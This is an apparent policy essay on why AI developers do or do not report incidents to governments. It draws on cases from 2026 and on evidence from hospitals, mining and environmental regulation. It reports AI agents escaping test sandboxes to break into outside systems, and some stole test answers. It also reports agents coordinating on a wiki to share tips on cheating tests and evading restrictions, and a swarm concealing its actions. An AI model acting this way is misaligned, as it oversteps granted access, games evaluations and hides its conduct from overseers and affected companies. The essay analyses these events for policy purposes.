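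There is a little evidence on AI itself. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. This is encouraging for companies that disclose early, but warning investors that chatbots can make mistakes is much easier than reporting a serious mistake that the company's own chatbot has just made.

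### How often organisations stay silent

In January 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that only about 20% of the victims of the ransomware group Hive had reported a problem to law enforcement. Hive locked its victims' files and demanded payment to unlock them. The share of organisations that report a failure is usually impossible to calculate, because nobody knows about those that stay silent. The FBI knew about Hive's victims because its agents had secretly got into the group's network in July 2022 and could see whom it had attacked.

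Roughly four in five victims of a serious crime didn't tell the police. The FBI had captured keys that could unlock their files, but the operation was secret, so the victims couldn't have known. The figure doesn't show why they didn't report. Some may have feared embarrassment, but others may have restored their files from backups or assumed that the police could do nothing.

Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that the companies involved had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The incidents came from databases that rely on media coverage, so they were already public and a filing would have revealed little. Yet the companies reported only 33 of them, or 1.7%. Meta, for instance, added AI agents to the risks it warns investors about without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

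Companies did not necessarily conceal the other 98%, because SEC rules require them to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A misleading AI-generated image in Google's search results is trivial next to its parent company's revenue. The sample also covers only companies registered with the SEC, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. But the count does show that companies rarely volunteer information about a failure in a document that already has a place for it.

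Publicity can also improve safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where fewer workers got hurt once operators had to include their safety records in reports to investors. Because operators could not keep their records quiet, the easiest way to avoid embarrassment was to have fewer accidents. In a voluntary programme, companies can instead avoid embarrassment by not reporting.

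### What stops hospital staff from reporting

*Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (Evans and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six South Australian hospitals about why they do not report incidents. The barrier they most often agreed with was lack of feedback (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses), ahead of both fear and lack of time. Only 43% of doctors knew how to get a report form, compared with 88% of nurses. Near misses were among the events that staff were least likely to report.

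Later reviews give more weight to fear. *Development of a Theoretical Framework of Factors Affecting Patient Safety Incident Reporting* (Archer, Hull and colleagues, 2017) found 748 mentions of barriers across 110 articles. The most common barrier was fear of adverse consequences, with 161 mentions (22%), followed by problems with reporting processes and systems (15%).

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Evans and colleagues counted people who agreed with a statement, while the review counted how often a barrier appeared in the literature. If researchers ask about fear more often than about feedback, fear will appear more often in the literature even if fewer staff feel it. The review shows that fear is widespread, but not that it is the main barrier for a typical nurse. Its fear category also covers more than reputation, since a nurse may fear a disciplinary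 hearing or a lawsuit more than the opinion of colleagues.

A nurse who reports a mistake has a manager to worry about, whereas a company has customers, investors and journalists. The surveys probably apply best before the company reports anything, when an engineer decides whether to tell a superior that a model has misbehaved. Both fear and the suspicion that nobody will act on the report matter at that step.

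A government programme could face the same suspicion. If a developer sends in a detailed account of a failure and never hears back, it has done the work of writing the report and learned nothing from it, even if the programme promises to keep the developer's name secret.

### When staying out looks worse

Reputation can also push companies into a programme. A company that had refused to let the government test a model would struggle to justify its refusal if the model then caused a disaster. Industry executives saw this risk in bypassing the American review. The press can also single out the only company that refuses to join, as it did with Meta in June 2026.

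Public scorecards add to this pressure. But the scorecard for the 2023 White House commitments could credit only what companies had published, so a developer that cared mainly about its score would do better to publish something minor than to tell the government something important in confidence.

A company that joins a programme earns public praise and reveals nothing bad about its models. Outsiders can also see which companies refuse, if they know who was invited. Reporting a failure gives outsiders bad news about the company, and nobody will criticise it for not reporting an event they have never heard of. Concern for reputation should therefore lead more companies to join but to report little once they have.

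In the United States, many AI companies take part in testing, but there is almost no routine reporting of incidents, which fits this prediction. But pressure from officials could produce the same pattern, because they too can see who has signed but not what a company leaves out.

Secret eligibility rules, like those of the August framework, make it harder to shame a company for staying out. A company also has less reason to stay silent about a failure once a journalist or an outside researcher is about to reveal it.

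### OpenAI and the German wiki

OpenAI faced this choice in the summer of 2026. DseWiki is a little-used German wiki for programmers. According to a study by four outside researchers, described in Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), 3,103 separate AI agents made 14,666 edits to 4,584 of its pages between 11 May and 2 July.

The agents used the site as a message board to swap tips on cheating in tests and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, they made backup copies. Reuters revealed the episode on 4 September. OpenAI officials had by then known about it for weeks, according to the Reuters report carried by The Standard, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter said the company kept it quiet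 while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had considered the episode "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". Misalignment here means behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question to write up in technical publications, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki activity.

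The timing suggests that reputation played a part. A second story about runaway agents would have been much more damaging just after the Hugging Face breach than at a quieter time. Representative Pat Ryan said he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI has also acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties made them public.

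Four people told Reuters that some investigators at OpenAI wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan goes further, alleging that executives pressed employees to keep quiet. Even if all of this is true, it would not show that reputation alone was the motive, because lawyers worry about lawsuits and regulators as well as bad publicity.

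OpenAI's explanation has some support. It had already published examples of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and no US law required it to disclose this one. The European code of practice it had signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). Slow disclosure was also normal at OpenAI before Hugging Face. It later admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and that it often waited to report several cases together (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

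Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot also took months to report similar incidents, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The delays could mean that the industry lacked a reporting standard, as OpenAI argued, or that every developer feared bad headlines.

The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. The date would help to separate the motives. If OpenAI sent the report before the Reuters story, it was willing to tell a regulator that could fine it but not the public, and fear of publicity becomes a much better explanation than fear of punishment. If it sent the report afterwards, we can infer little from it, since the incident was already public.

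OpenAI does not always make formal reports in Europe either. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed none on the RubyGems intrusion, although the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, knew about the case and was in contact with the company. The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

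On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases, one from October 2025, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. After the earlier exposure, staying silent apparently did less to protect its reputation, because journalists and researchers were already looking for more incidents. Releasing six cases together may also have attracted less bad publicity than releasing them one at a time. OpenAI warned readers not to treat the reports as a guide to how often its models misbehave, a mistake that makes a company that reports incidents look worse than one that doesn't.

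Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. They include cases where OpenAI may have to notify third parties, and these are likely to be among the most embarrassing.

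The framework covers public disclosure, but OpenAI said it was also working on ways to report incidents to the US government. It hopes that other developers will adopt similar standards. If they did, OpenAI would no longer risk looking more dangerous than its rivals just because it reports more.

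## Penalties that follow from what a company disclosed

A company willing to accept bad publicity may still fear that its report will be used as evidence against it. A retroactive penalty is a sanction for past conduct, based either on information the company volunteered or on a rule the government made or began to enforce only afterwards. The term covers several dangers, and a promise that removes one can leave the others.

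### New rules, old rules, lawsuits and crimes

A government might write a new rule and apply it to something a company has already done. This risk is mostly theoretical for crimes, since the US Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights both forbid retroactive criminal laws. Regulators have more freedom to interpret an existing rule more broadly than anyone expected when the company acted, and a company that has described its conduct in detail makes a convenient first case.

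Often the penalty comes from a rule that already existed but that the government lacked the evidence to enforce. Suppose the law already requires developers to assess the risks of their tests. If a developer reports that an agent escaped from a test, officials can use the report to argue that the developer's assessment was poor. The rule is not unfair, but the developer might have avoided punishment by keeping quiet.

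Lawsuits are harder for a government to prevent, because a victim or a campaign group may sue even if the agency that received the report decides not to penalise the company. In American civil cases each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a report written for officials can be used in court unless the law protects it.

A safety test can also create a risk of criminal liability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for warning the government about dangerous capabilities. A model that produces classified nuclear information would be a difficult case for such a system. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be classified from the moment it exists, even if its author never saw a classified document. An evaluator who asks a model for a bomb design to test whether it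 can produce one could end up with a file that nobody at the company has clearance to hold, and sending it to a colleague for a second opinion might make the legal problem worse.

The risk of prosecution is probably smaller than it sounds. The Act's main offence of communicating such information requires an intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or at least reason to believe that this will happen. A developer who alerts the government is unlikely to meet that requirement. Testing in classified settings, which the CAISI agreements allow, also avoids much of the problem. Still, the developer faces this risk only because it ran the test, so a company can avoid it by never asking its model about nuclear weapons.

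### The break-outs of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its infrastructure and taken credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model the system used. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, had carried out the attack during an internal test of hacking skill. Both had a reduced tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment, then broke into Hugging Face's production database to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's security team had noticed the unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack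 when the two teams made contact.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the following day. It notified the organisations involved on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. In the most serious incident, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company.

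Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests with it. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that the two victims the company had managed to reach had not detected the break-ins. Without the review, they might never have learned that an AI model had been inside their systems.

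Both companies told the European Commission before they told the public. A Commission official confirmed this on 31 July, in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, and said officials would see whether they needed to "follow up more formally". The Commission therefore remained free to use what the companies had told it.

### The European response

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, three days after Anthropic's announcement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but that for the first year the office could only engage with companies informally.

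The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical developer with annual sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. If a report created a 2% chance of that fine, the expected cost of reporting would rise by $12 million. A company also cannot safely stop cooperating once officials start asking questions. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing an information request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own".

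In early September the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models, but it did not name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had skipped some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. This suggests that cooperation can spare a company a formal request.

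On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-outs. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing that report, says the AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected European companies and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the Commission received their replies on 24 November.

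On 4 December, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing their replies. Two days later its position was the same, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It had not fined either company.

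It may not have the power to do so, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and the break-outs happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He called it a stretch to claim a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, also believe the rules do not cover testing, but they regard this as a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected.

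The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Another official told Euronews that the Commission would not police tests as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the European market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and its breach affected customers in the EU. Bloomberg's sources described a different route to enforcement, in which the incidents would count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

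OpenAI's own account may help the Commission. On 28 July the company said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack and that the pre-release model involved was an internal prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seems to have been on the market already, which would make it harder to argue that the incident involved only models still in development.

The outcome also affects whether the companies' disclosures were voluntary. If the Act covers these escapes, it may have obliged the companies to report them, because Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents. The Commission would then be enforcing an existing rule with powers it gained after the event. If the exemption applies, the companies volunteered everything, but the Commission can't fine them under the Act. The uncertainty should worry other developers most. They have to decide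 whether to speak up before they know if the law applies, and officials may settle on the broader reading after seeing what they disclosed.

### Lawsuits and subpoenas in the United States

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI and indicated that it would not take legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), which also reports that Nvidia announced an agreement in September to buy Hugging Face. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), decided that someone else should sue, and LASST filed a suit against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September.

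The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a state law, in effect since January, that would stop OpenAI from arguing in its defence that its agents acted on their own. LASST wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and make the company change how it develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

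LASST may struggle to show it has a right to sue, since nobody hacked it. It argues that the breach still harmed it, because it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. But Whitmer said the same legal argument would apply to incidents at other AI companies, so every developer deciding whether to publish an incident has reason to watch the case.

The suit also illustrates how opponents can use details that a company has disclosed. OpenAI had worked with two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, on an independent assessment of its models' behaviour. Their reports described a swarm of about 700 agents that tried to hide what it had done. The complaint alleges that roughly 700 agents took part, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

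On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents, among other things, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC had begun its investigation over the summer and has not said that the July disclosures prompted it. Even so, the subpoenas complicate any American reporting programme, because a company that sends CAISI a candid report has to consider what the FTC might do with the same facts, and CAISI can't make promises on the FTC's behalf.

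### Whether disclosure made matters worse

In July, Arnold and Llerena warned that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The treatment of Google gives some support to this. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May during tests run by Irregular, the contractor involved in Anthropic's incidents. The causes were also similar, as the test environment had an internet connection it should not have had, and in one test the fictional target shared its name with a real company, as had happened with Claude.

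Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but chose not to tell the public, on the grounds that Gemini had done no damage. It confirmed the incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Virkkunen mentioned Google DeepMind's and Meta's incidents in a speech on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, but the reported investigations concern only OpenAI and Anthropic.

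Google may have fared better than Anthropic for reasons other than its silence. Google says that Gemini stopped once it detected that it had reached real companies, whereas one of the Claude models kept attacking after it detected that its target was real. Claude's malicious package also reached systems unrelated to the test. And Google's case became public seven weeks after Anthropic's, so investigators may not have got to it yet.

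Google may have received a request that nobody has reported. The Commission had sent more than 30 requests by early October, on subjects ranging from copyright to safety. Virkkunen said the first ones went to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If so, the Commission was not singling out companies that had disclosed problems.

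Another, more ordinary explanation for the scrutiny is that the models broke into other people's computers. A regulator that ignored the break-ins because the developers had admitted them would be failing the victims. OpenAI also had limited room to stay silent. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, called in the police and hired forensic specialists to study it, so OpenAI may have expected them to identify its models eventually.

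Anthropic's case is a better test. The victims had not noticed the break-ins, which Anthropic found only because it went looking. If the Commission fines Anthropic, other developers could reasonably conclude that it would have been better off not looking. They would learn less about the cost of volunteering from a fine for OpenAI alone, because they could assume investigators would have caught OpenAI anyway.

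The detail in a disclosure can matter as much as the decision to disclose. OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes two earlier warning signs. In May, agents used a piece of internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised the same software and caused an outage. Other developers can learn a lot from this, but a regulator could also use it as evidence of poor risk assessment, so a cautious lawyer might cut such a passage from the next report.

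None of this shows that the companies would have done better by staying silent, because nobody yet knows how harshly regulators would treat a developer caught hiding a serious break-out.

### Signs of a deterrent effect

Disclosure spread quickly in July 2026, which makes that month a useful baseline for judging whether fear of penalties now deters companies. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and published within a week of finding the incidents. Irregular told Google about the Gemini breaches at around the same time. If fear of penalties is a deterrent, companies will probably take longer to publish comparable incidents, and fewer will search old test records after a competitor reports a problem.

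If journalists, victims and other outsiders are the first to reveal a growing share of incidents, companies are probably withholding more. Shorter reports, with fewer details of what staff knew beforehand, would also suggest that penalties are deterring disclosure. The number of published incidents is a poor guide because it would also fall if companies became better at containing their models.

Such an effect might show up only in Europe. A developer could keep briefing American officials while telling the AI Office no more than the law requires.

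There was no clear sign of any of this by early December. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the few AI laboratories not to have disclosed a security lapse. Its silence is ambiguous, because it learned of the breaches in late July, long before the formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public. It might have anticipated such trouble or just wanted to avoid bad publicity.

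OpenAI, by contrast, published six more cases and its new disclosure framework on 16 September, a week after news of the Commission's first requests. That is some evidence against a deterrent effect, but OpenAI was also trying to repair the damage from the wiki story, and no plan for formal proceedings against it had yet been reported.

In October the Commission's panel of independent experts raised concerns that many incidents may be going unreported. They may be right, but Bot Mutiny's account includes no estimate of how many and no evidence that the number has grown. Two months is also too short to tell, particularly as lawyers tend to slow down everything a company under investigation publishes.

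### Avoiding the record in the first place

Counts of disclosures will miss a company that responds to the risk of penalties by not looking for problems. Environmental regulators have worried about this for decades. Many firms audit their own compliance with pollution rules, but an audit that finds a violation also creates a document that a regulator or plaintiff can use against them.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) analyses how penalties affect a company's decisions about whether to look for violations and then whether to fix those it finds. A penalty that encourages one can discourage the other.

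An example with invented figures shows the difficulty. A factory has a 50% chance of having a leak that breaks the law. An audit costs 1, and repairing a leak costs 2. The regulator has a 10% chance of proving the violation if there has been no audit and a 40% chance if an audit has left a record of it. The full fine is 100, and repairing the leak does not cancel the earlier violation. The table gives the company's expected cost under three policies.

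| Company's choice | Full fine for everyone | Fine of 10 for everyone | Fine of 10 only after an audit and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not look | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Audit and repair | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| Audit but do not repair | 21 | 3 | 21 |

When the company faces the full fine, its best option is not to look for the leak. Cutting the fine for everyone doesn't help, because companies that don't look also pay less. The company audits and repairs the leak only if it must do both to get the smaller fine.

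Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore suggest linking fines to how hard a company investigated itself. Regulators often can't observe that effort directly, so they propose looking at how the violation was discovered, whether the company disclosed it and what the company did to correct it. By those standards Anthropic would deserve a large reduction in any fine. It searched its own records, stopped its cyber tests on the day it saw the first signs of trouble and told the victims within four days.

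Their argument is theoretical, but a second paper offers some evidence. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations companies disclosed under the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more likely to involve reporting failures than emissions. Companies may have been avoiding audits that could turn up something serious, or fixing serious problems without telling anyone. But inspectors may concentrate on serious pollution, which would produce a similar gap even if companies hid nothing.

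An AI developer can't avoid keeping records as easily as a factory can, because it needs logs of what its models do in order to improve them. Evidence of a break-out may therefore exist whether or not anyone looks for it. But the company can avoid reading the logs closely or writing down what they mean. Some OpenAI investigators reportedly met resistance over the German wiki, as this theory would predict, although OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

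Badly designed reporting laws can add to the problem. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company's duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has an incentive to do it badly or skip it.

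## Distrust of the government that receives the information

A promise of secrecy or leniency is only as reliable as the government that makes it. A company has to judge whether the agency can keep a secret, whether its staff understand the information they receive, whether officials will use it against firms they dislike, and whether new leaders will keep their predecessors' promises.

These doubts need different remedies. Better computer security makes leaks less likely, but it does not reassure a company that expects officials to act against it. Good engineers help an agency read a report correctly, though the next commerce secretary can replace them.

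All four doubts came up in the US government's dealings with Anthropic in 2026. Much of the record is public because Anthropic sued, but it covers only one company, which quarrelled with the government far more openly than its rivals did. It is therefore better evidence of what officials can do than of what most developers expect.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the mass surveillance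 that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

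A supply-chain-risk designation lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, had demanded a say in operational decisions, and had become increasingly hostile in the press. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more calmly that the military faces real uncertainty if the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

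The Pentagon had issued designations under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Lin noted that Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March, after the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, which made little sense if they believed the company was a saboteur.

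On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat the restrictions as still in force, despite the California ruling.

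On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

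This was a contract dispute, and Anthropic had not reported a failure or submitted a model for safety testing, but the evidence the government used could affect how candid other developers are with officials. Michael's memo included a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, even though Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and any developer that explains its safeguards to government testers has to admit something similar.

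Seventeen former national security officials who supported a rehearing argued that no company can keep a commitment to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

The memo also gives some reason to doubt officials' technical understanding. It warned of backdoors and of a model that could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. But a deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it once it is on the Pentagon's systems. In court, the government backed away from the claim about access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael may have misunderstood the technology, or he may have needed to justify a decision Hegseth had already announced. Either would worry a company about to give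 the government a technical report.

Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the consequences of being associated with it. By comparison, the largest European fine in the earlier example was $600 million. A safe harbour would not have covered Anthropic's losses, because they were not a penalty for anything it had reported.

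### The export-control directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection.

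Three days after the release, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review described the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

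The government's information came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share a report by its researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Nothing in public accounts suggests that officials relied on what they learned from testing the model before its release.

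Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a national security threat that it did not specify. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details either.

The government argued that Mythos had reached a new level of dangerous capability, and that officials needed time to strengthen the country's defences before anyone released a model at that level. An official told Axios that the directive applied only to Anthropic's models because other companies' models did not reach that level. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed a "lack of seriousness" at the company, and said the government would never have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access when officials raised it. According to The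 Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, officials had also checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, nobody could release a frontier model. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the move "baffling". Ball pointed out that the administration had loosened controls on advanced chips for China but was now cutting off close allies that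 were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

Officials may have been right to worry at first. They had less than a day to judge a report from a credible company, and a serious bypass could have done a lot of damage over a weekend. But they had helped test the same safeguards in the preceding weeks, which apparently did little to reassure them. Anthropic had done what a voluntary testing programme asks of a developer and still lost its main new product within three days.

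The episode also bears on whether officials can keep safety reports confidential. Amazon had privately given the government a safety report, and its spokesperson said that the company does not share the details of such discussions. Within two days Axios had named Amazon as the source, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concerns with the White House. The leaks may have come from Anthropic or Amazon rather than from officials. Still, the next company that finds a flaw in a business partner's model knows that the press could name it within days if it tells the government.

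### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again on 1 July.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the government acted, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own specialists rated the earlier safeguards much more highly than the officials who ordered the shutdown did. There is no public account of whether those officials consulted CAISI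 first.

Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Other developers can learn very little from that about what would get their own models banned, or what they would have to do to get a ban lifted.

Anthropic also made new commitments to the government. It promised earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own engineers available to help the testers. It also promised to tell officials promptly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and to set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work. But the company announced the commitments on the day the controls ended, so it is hard to call them entirely voluntary.

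The administration also put pressure on OpenAI to restrict a release, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government, but said it did not want this to become the long-term default.

### Instability at CAISI

A developer that trusts CAISI's current staff still has to consider who will be there in a year. When the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, in remarks quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Less than a year later, his department was signing up Google, Microsoft and xAI to have their models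 tested.

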